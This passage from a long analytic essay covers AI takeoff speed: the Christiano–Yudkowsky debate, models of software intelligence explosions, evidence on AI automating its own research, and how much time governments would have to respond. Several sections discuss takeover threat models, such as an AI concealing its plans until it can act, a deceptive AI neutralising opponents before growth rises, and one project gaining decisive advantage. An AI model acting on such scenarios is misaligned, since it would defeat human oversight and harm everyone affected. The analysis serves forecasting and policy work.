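Christiano considered this pattern very common in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. That exception weakens the case for using the atomic bomb as a model for AI. No weapon before 1945 was a hundredth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so leaders had no weaker version to learn from. If Christiano is right, leaders will have several years' experience with powerful AI before the most powerful systems arrive.

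By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts, a research group, applied the general form of this test to history and found apparent exceptions only before 3000 BC, when output seems to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this measure. Estimates of output for the distant past are very rough, though, and none of these earlier changes involved a technology that could do its own research.

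The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how quick a takeoff can be and still count as slow. In the example, AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. The table shows the numbers, with human output constant at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
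| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output almost doubles over the first four years and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. But a finance minister who became worried when growth reached 7% would have only two years before the start of the year in which the economy doubled. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the takeoff would be fast by the same test.

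Christiano's slow takeoff also brings large effects earlier, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will inevitably take "slow" to mean more time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Yudkowsky disputed nearly all of this in a point-by-point reply, published with a conversation between him and Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that the effects come earlier only relative to the date of superintelligence, which itself depends on which theory is right. His main objection was that 95% of a technology does not give even 10% of its effect. For example, an almost working nuclear reactor existed before the first working one, but only an hour before. Similarly, he said, an AI would wait while it could conceal only most of its plans, but might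 act once it could conceal all of them, even if the technical difference was very small.

He also thought that regulations and habits would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. He expected world output to grow at around 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical difference can have huge consequences, but not how often this happens. Christiano's case for slow takeoff is stronger for abilities that companies can sell, because developers with billions of dollars to recover will look for every profitable use of a weaker model. Nobody develops abilities such as deception gradually for customers, so Yudkowsky's case for fast takeoff is stronger there.

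### What an outsider could miss by watching the economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to measuring takeoff by world output. He argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. It might come on the day a dangerous system starts running, or even years earlier. Growth comes only after firms have adopted AI widely enough to produce more, so it need not coincide with the point of no return.

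His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies could no longer do much to prevent their rise. But world economic growth did not clearly accelerate until about 1850, so someone who relied on output figures would have noticed the change roughly 150 years too late.

Kokotajlo also described two futures in which the economic measure gives the wrong answer about takeoff speed. In the first, firms need several years to put new AI to use, but a deceptive AI can neutralise its opponents much faster. AI is visibly advancing and there are plenty of warnings, but growth doesn't jump from 3% to 300% a year until after humans have lost control. In the second, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is too expensive to transform the economy, but the AI is clever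 enough to take control. Output later grows gradually enough to pass Christiano's test, even though the AI took control with little warning.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that firms can deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so the economy could accelerate in the months or years before much better versions exist. This is plausible for software that firms can start using online, but less so for factories, hospitals and other places where equipment or regulations have to change first.

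An outsider has until the point of no return to act. Official output figures describe past months, and an official who saw one unusual number would probably wait for another before asking a president to act. Economic growth gives a late but useful warning if Christiano is right, but it may give none if Kokotajlo is right. A government that watches only the economy is therefore assuming that Christiano is right, which is unresolved. It would do better to watch for the things Kokotajlo thought mattered more, such as AI accidents, how many projects are close to the lead, and whether people in power take the risk seriously.

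### Speed and continuity

A takeoff can be fast without being sudden, though people often treat the two as the same. Speed is how long the whole change takes, while continuity is whether progress comes in steps small enough to follow. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA notes that writers use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, but its textbook shows a takeoff that is both fast and continuous.

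Suppose AI has to become about 1,000 times as capable to go from human level to far beyond it. Project A doubles its AI's ability every month and finishes in ten months without a sudden jump, so its takeoff is fast but continuous. Project B's AI doubles only once a year, except that one discovery makes it sixteen times as capable overnight, which would normally take four years. Its takeoff lasts about six years, so it is slow but discontinuous.

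A government could predict each step of project A from the previous ones and still act too late. If it took eight months to assess the AI, as long as Britain took to start testing unreleased models, the AI would be 256 times as capable by the time it finished. With project B, the government would have years to prepare, but its forecasts would fail on the night of the discovery. If the jump carried the AI past the point of no return, the earlier years of steady progress would have given little warning.

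Whether takeoff looks continuous also depends on who is observing it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, measures takeoff by physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. In the fast takeoff she describes, AI improves itself for months while physical technology changes little, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. People inside the company developing the AI could see its ability rise smoothly throughout, but the change would feel abrupt to people outside.

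On the slow view, AI also has to automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain before the feedback becomes strong. Outsiders would then see physical changes earlier, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss the danger expect no takeoff at all, even if they think AGI is close. A minister could therefore hear "AGI in two years" from two advisers and not realise that one expects a modest rise in productivity and the other a complete change in the world.

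*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the safest takeoff would be slow and continuous, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

### Which predictions have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's side predictions about fifteen years after their debate began. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to type millions of facts about the world into a computer by hand, would not lead to general AI. Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc well before it could learn from ordinary writing, which is how language models learned. Yudkowsky was also right that AI would probably arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson had thought brain copying slightly more likely to come first.

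Hanson did better on the questions most relevant to takeoff. Developers converged on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for text often helps with speech and images too. They can also adapt one model for new tasks, or even average the weights of two related models and get a model that works. Chinese companies have since trained models on the answers of American ones, which passes on some of the American models' skills without access to their weights. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of exchange to be very difficult.

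Yudkowsky also underestimated the importance of hardware. He guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. In December 2008, he listed buying a supercomputer to run neural networks as one way people avoid the problem of understanding intelligence. Running such a mind on a desktop may still be possible in principle, but AI advanced by using more compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that was the breakthrough of 2012, depended on graphics chips to train a much larger network, and the compute used in leading training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

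The post concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, and perhaps much better, but the industry of 2026 doesn't match either man's picture well. Five developers hold most of the frontier compute, so the industry is far more concentrated than the broad economy of cooperating AIs that Hanson imagined. But a good open-weight model follows the leaders by about half a year, at least in cyber skills, so no single project has kept its advances to itself.

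Christiano was right that weaker AI would be useful and attract enormous investment before anything overwhelming arrived. By June 2026 a single Anthropic model had reached hundreds of millions of people. The four-year doubling of output has not happened yet. Ordinary growth so far fits the early years of Christiano's slow takeoff, but it also fits Yudkowsky's forecast that output will stay on trend until overwhelming AI arrives, so economic figures do not yet favor either view.

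In 2008, Yudkowsky named outcomes that would count against his theory. In one, programmers with only partial understanding would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely but possible, and it is close to what happened. His theory ruled out an AI that kept improving smoothly beyond the level of a very smart human without ever setting off an intelligence explosion. Models now outperform most human specialists at some tasks, such as finding software flaws, and no explosion has followed. He could fairly answer that these models do not yet direct their own development.

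No one has yet observed what happens after crossover, because people still direct research at the leading companies. Hanson's evidence about copying comes from a period when human researchers changed jobs, published papers and released models. It may not apply if AI makes most of a company's discoveries and the company keeps them secret. The rest of the disagreement is about whether recalcitrance rises more slowly than the effort AI adds, which researchers can now try to measure.

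## Models of takeoff speed and the evidence so far

Bostrom's relation between effort and recalcitrance had no units, so nobody could calculate with it. Economists and AI forecasters have since restated it in terms of quantities they can estimate, and the leading companies have begun to publish how much of their own research AI does. The estimates are still too rough to rule out either a takeoff of a few months or no takeoff at all.

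### How the feedback loop works

Developers improve AI by using more compute or by improving the software, which includes training methods, data, the design of the network and the programs around it. They have to wait for chip factories and data centres to supply more compute, but they can use better software almost immediately on chips they already have.

Suppose AI can do all the research at a company. The loop then has three steps:

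1. AI systems running on the company's chips find a better way to train or run models.
2. With the improvement, the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or a more capable AI.
3. This larger or better workforce finds the next improvement.

If each round takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates without any new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

OpenAI's chips could provide the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second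 gives 20 million, and the paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a less favourable case, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software made them more efficient.

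### Returns to research and doubling times

Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and dies out if it grows more slowly.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two such systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

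The returns to research, r, summarise this in one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. To double efficiency, cumulative research therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, the workforce is also twice as large each time. So

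*length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

When r is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra workforce cancel out, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In Forethought's illustration, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The table shows how long they take if the first doubling takes six months, and if it takes one month. Six months is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, and one month is near the fast end of its guess for the pace just after AI takes over all the research.

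| r | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Ten doublings, first takes 6 months | Ten doublings, first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 3 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 29 months | 5 months |
| 1 | Same length | 60 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 511 years | 85 years |

Small changes in r matter far more below 1 than above it. The starting pace matters too, and a loop that eventually dies out can still begin quickly. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would become about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

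The longest times in the table are unrealistic because the calculation holds the number of chips fixed. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, new chips alone would make the AI workforce 1,000 times as large in seven and a half years. AI could also speed up chip supply. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in chip design and production as well as in software.

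Physical limits, by contrast, slow progress. With r fixed at 2 and a first doubling of six months, the formula gives infinite progress after about 20 and a half months, which is impossible. As software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run, r has to fall towards zero. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is, as with the limits Benthall described.

The calculation also ignores the speed-up that AI provides before it can do all the research, and the time that experiments and training take.

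### Estimates of r

This line of work goes back to a compute-centred model that Davidson published in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of takeoff in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Like Christiano, Davidson mainly measured takeoff by economic output, but he also modelled hardware and software. Later papers study the software loop separately because it could move fastest.

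Nobody can observe r for AI researchers yet, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from human researchers by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

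Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. They raised them to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the data leave out both improvements made after the main training run and most new abilities. They then lowered that to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because compute had been growing throughout the period they studied. That range includes both a runaway takeoff and one that dies out.

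Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three.

Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. What now takes a year would then take five weeks. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the first nine doublings take about 17 months.

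The formula above would give 82% for the same r. Chan and colleagues get 76% because, in the averages they use, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. That is questionable. Most economists would expect it to less than double the rate, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With 82%, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people.

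The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision. As a check, they also estimated r from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year and research input grew slightly faster, which puts r just below 1. This measure ignores everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, so the true figure may be higher.

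### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. A company with 20 million AI researchers and the same number of chips might just have a longer queue of untested ideas.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading company. In a standard economic model, this means a 1% increase in compute raises research output by about 0.67%, while a 1% increase in researchers raises it by only about 0.33%. So if the workforce grows while compute stays fixed, r falls to a third of its previous value. The table applies this reduction to Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Forethought's figures reflect a smaller reduction, which Eth and Davidson chose by judgement.

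| Estimate | r while compute grows | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, best guess | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs | About 1 | About 0.3 |

That model still assumes that more researchers always help a little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused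 an explosion.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Its two estimates contradict each other. Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. Counting how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

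The answers differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. They seem to have done so because compute was a cheaper alternative to staff if the price of compute is the relevant measure, but because they couldn't do without the experiments if the relevant measure is the price of an experiment.

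Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company and year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That conflicts with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The error matters little if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

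Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. One is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative enough, but not if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. A company would use the same efficiency gains to train more powerful models, so its chips could still run only a fixed number of tests at that scale.

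They also argue that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage does not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. A company could get a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments it runs. For progress to keep accelerating on the same chips, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from each experiment.

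Eth and Davidson expect AI to get more out of limited compute. AI systems doing research could find mistakes before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving the tools around a model. A shortage of compute would probably still lower r a good deal, but it is unclear from the evidence whether r would fall below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the effect of compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find.

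### Human tasks and training time

Research could also stall on tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that a research team could achieve with unlimited compute:

*maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))*

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, people and AI together can achieve at most 100 times as much as the people could alone. If AI can do 99%, the maximum is 10,000 times. If progress on one task cannot make up at all for a lack of progress on another, the maximums are 10 and 100 times. Because the maximum depends so heavily on the last few tasks, a company could automate most of its research well before it sees the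 full effect.

Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with doublings that last weeks. Companies could repeatedly improve existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency cuts training time to a third and leaves a tenfold gain for a stronger model. Training time would therefore delay an explosion but probably not prevent it, unless progress depends on long runs.

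### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

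The second figure is more relevant to takeoff, because people can still make every important decision even when AI writes most of the code. Both figures come from a company that sells coding agents. OpenAI reported a similar trend in July 2026, saying the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI is still unreliable at some of this work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

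Research also requires taste, which is researchers' term for judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Taste matters for the compute objection because better experiments use fewer chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments by giving models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every test, using a single H100 chip with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

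Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt at about a thirtieth of the cost and with 2.3 times less compute on average, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

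The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of the models' final results is still improving at the old pace. Measured against the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which frontier research often does not.

If the three-month trend continued and applied to real frontier research, a fixed stock of chips would become 16 times as productive every year, and the compute objection would be much weaker. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their result into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it rests on a trend less than a year old.

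AI seems much weaker at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers later published in 2026. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level at matching the earlier work those papers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. The test measures similarity to human choices, so it counts a good idea that nobody else pursued as a failure. Even so, AI that runs a well-defined project better than an expert may still need people to choose the project.

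### Faster tasks and faster overall progress

A large speed-up on one task can have a small effect on a whole project. Suppose an improvement takes ten days: four to write code, four to wait for experiments and two to decide what to do next. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the whole improvement takes six and a half days, so progress is about 1.5 times as fast. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need 2.3 times less compute, progress becomes about 2.4 times as fast.

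This helps explain why reported speed-ups vary so much. The average Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People may also misjudge their own productivity, and a 2025 study found that AI made experienced developers slower. No published study has measured how much AI speeds up a whole research programme at a leading company.

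Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. On their assumptions, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The best Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. If AI had little effect on research productivity at the start of that period and made research four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold.

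The loop would therefore have a bit more than half the strength it needs. Even this is probably too high, because the staff likely overestimated the gain when they put it at fourfold. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required more than a ninefold gain.

An average over more than a year can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably getting close. Two of the researchers behind the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

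An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can score, such as making training cheaper. Progress there could be very fast without improving AI's judgement in areas where feedback is slow. The acceleration could still spread to those areas, for example if AI found a much more efficient way for models to learn.

### How forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they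 reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason to expect test scores and company revenue to rise faster than most forecasters predict. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because a forecaster can underestimate steady progress without being wrong about the feedback loop. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

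Expectations for broader abilities differ even more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

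These statements do not directly contradict each other. An AI could take over without outperforming professionals in every occupation, and a high risk can still be well below 50%. The wording of a question also affects the answers, as it did in the survey of 352 researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.

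Definitions explain only part of the gap, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would force people to reconsider. One proposed sign is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, which should lead anyone who expects AGI to be far off to revise their assumptions. Anthropic was at 26% in August 2026, by its own, somewhat different measure.

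## How an outsider's chances depend on takeoff speed

A government may have to act before researchers agree on r, the returns to research, but it can work out how much time it would have under each value. Suppose takeoff consists of ten doublings of software efficiency, the first taking six months, and the government notices only after the fourth. By then, the leading company's software is 16 times as efficient as it was at the start.

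| r | Outsider notices after | Time left | Time left if the first doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 months | 4.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 1.4 | 18 months | 10.5 months | Under 8 weeks |
| 1 | 24 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 23 years | 4 years |

Early warning helps the outsider most when takeoff accelerates. With r at 2, four tenths of the doublings but three quarters of the time have passed when the outsider notices. Noticing two doublings earlier would increase the time left from 4.5 months to 9.6. With r at 0.7, it would add about two years to the 23 years left, which hardly matters.

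These figures are generous because they include all the time up to the end of the tenth doubling. If outside action stops working after the seventh doubling, a government has just over three months when r is 2.

### Which responses fit

The next table compares the time left with how long similar actions have taken. It omits the case where r is 0.7, because the 23 years left in that case are enough for every action in the table.

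| Action | Measured time | 4.5 months left | 10.5 months left | 36 months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against one company (Fable 5 letter) | 3 days | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Voluntary testing scheme (June 2026 order) | About 4 months, including the new tests | Barely | Fits | Fits |
| Expert team able to test unreleased models (Britain) | 8 months | Too late | Fits | Fits |
| Agreement with the leading companies (White House accord) | 9 months to the first deadlines | Too late | Fits | Fits |
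| Rebuilding a research team, as after a takeover (Meta) | 10 months | Too late | Barely | Fits |
| New agency under a new law (NASA) | 12 months | Too late | Too late | Fits |
| Rival project (xAI) | 23 months | Too late | Too late | Doubtful |

A government with 4.5 months left has time to give an order, but not to first recruit people who could advise it on whether the order is wise. If it had only three weeks, a repair that took as long as the eighteen days Anthropic and the government spent on Fable's safeguards would use up most of that time.

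A president could in theory seize a company quickly, but a court could end the seizure, as happened 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills. On that timeline, a president who started with 4.5 months left would lose the company with about 80 days to go.

It is doubtful that a rival project could catch up even with 36 months left, because the leader keeps improving its software. When r is 1, the leader doubles its software efficiency almost four more times in the 23 months it takes to build the rival. If the rival then matches the software the leader had when construction began, it is still nearly 16 times less efficient than the leader. When r is 0.7, the leader doubles its efficiency only about once in the same time, and a rich newcomer has a realistic chance of catching up.

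### What Bostrom expected at each speed

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without numbers. In a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or more, governments can try one approach after another and train new experts, and groups that expect to lose out can organise. In a moderate takeoff, governments can use the systems they already have but have little time to build new ones or settle complicated disputes. In a fast takeoff, which lasts days at most, only earlier preparation helps. A blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his warning: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

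Most of the cases in the tables last months or years, so they are moderate on his scale, and they fit his description. Existing powers take effect in time, but new agencies mostly don't.

A slow takeoff might also lead more people to want to act. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that concern about AI safety would then spread through society until it had at least as much support as work on climate change. They think this could multiply the total work on the problem, perhaps hundreds of times over. Researchers would also know better what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

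The post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives a reason to doubt this. Its author guesses that people will more readily halt a project when the danger is sudden and the threshold is clear, as with switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without reconsidering the whole project. The author admits that these examples are very limited, and they don't show a project being halted. Physicists asked whether the first atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, concluded that it would not, and went ahead. Still, the clear threshold gave them a moment to check, which gradual progress may never provide.

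### Whether a small lead lasts

An outsider has more options if several projects advance together, because it can buy or copy much of what the leading project has. Christiano expected projects to advance together. In the reply that Grace printed, he argued that a small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. The small group usually sells or leases its technology, because it is more useful when more people use it. In a war the group may keep it secret, but then coalitions form and share their technology until only a handful of factions remain.

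He also thought that force would favour governments, and that a company that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking everyone else's. He allowed for one dangerous exception, in which the ability to do AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. A slow change of this kind would not matter much, because others would see it coming.

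*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have done so, since iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead equivalent to those 30 years would be three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times.

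A project might keep such a lead because leaks and theft of secrets would not become 10 to 100 times faster. It also might not need to sell its discoveries. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and that its parent company paid for losses of something like a billion dollars a year. Christiano replied that a project that refused to sell its discoveries would have less money for research than competitors that sold theirs.

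In the doubling sketch, the same lead in months can become a larger gap in ability. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress three months later. At the start, software efficiency doubles every six months, so the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's.

| r | Leader's advantage at the start | Leader's advantage when it completes the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
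| 2 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 1.02 times |

When r is 2, the follower has only just finished its fifth doubling when the leader finishes its tenth, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient as the follower's. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to defeat other countries, which also have armies, factories and chips.

Kokotajlo's example contains an arithmetic slip. He imagined that the lead might narrow to six months and said this would be like 15 to 150 years of progress during the industrial revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

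He later withdrew the argument because of a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. When most discoveries are public, both the leader and its competitors advance faster, and the gap in time shrinks. For example, a company with 36 secret ideas is three years ahead if its competitors find one idea a month, but less than four months ahead if they find ten.

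The follower in the table stays three months behind only if the two projects learn little from each other or from public research. Kokotajlo still believed that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He added that a company might take control of a government by lobbying it instead of fighting it. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller organisation could.

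An outsider's chances therefore depend largely on where the leading company's discoveries come from. Christiano's argument is stronger as long as companies hire each other's staff and learn from published work. Kokotajlo's original argument becomes more plausible if one company's AI makes most of its discoveries in secret. The government of the country where that company is based could then remove most of the immediate danger by controlling a single project. A foreign government without that power would fall further behind every month it waited.

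### Whether governments would take control

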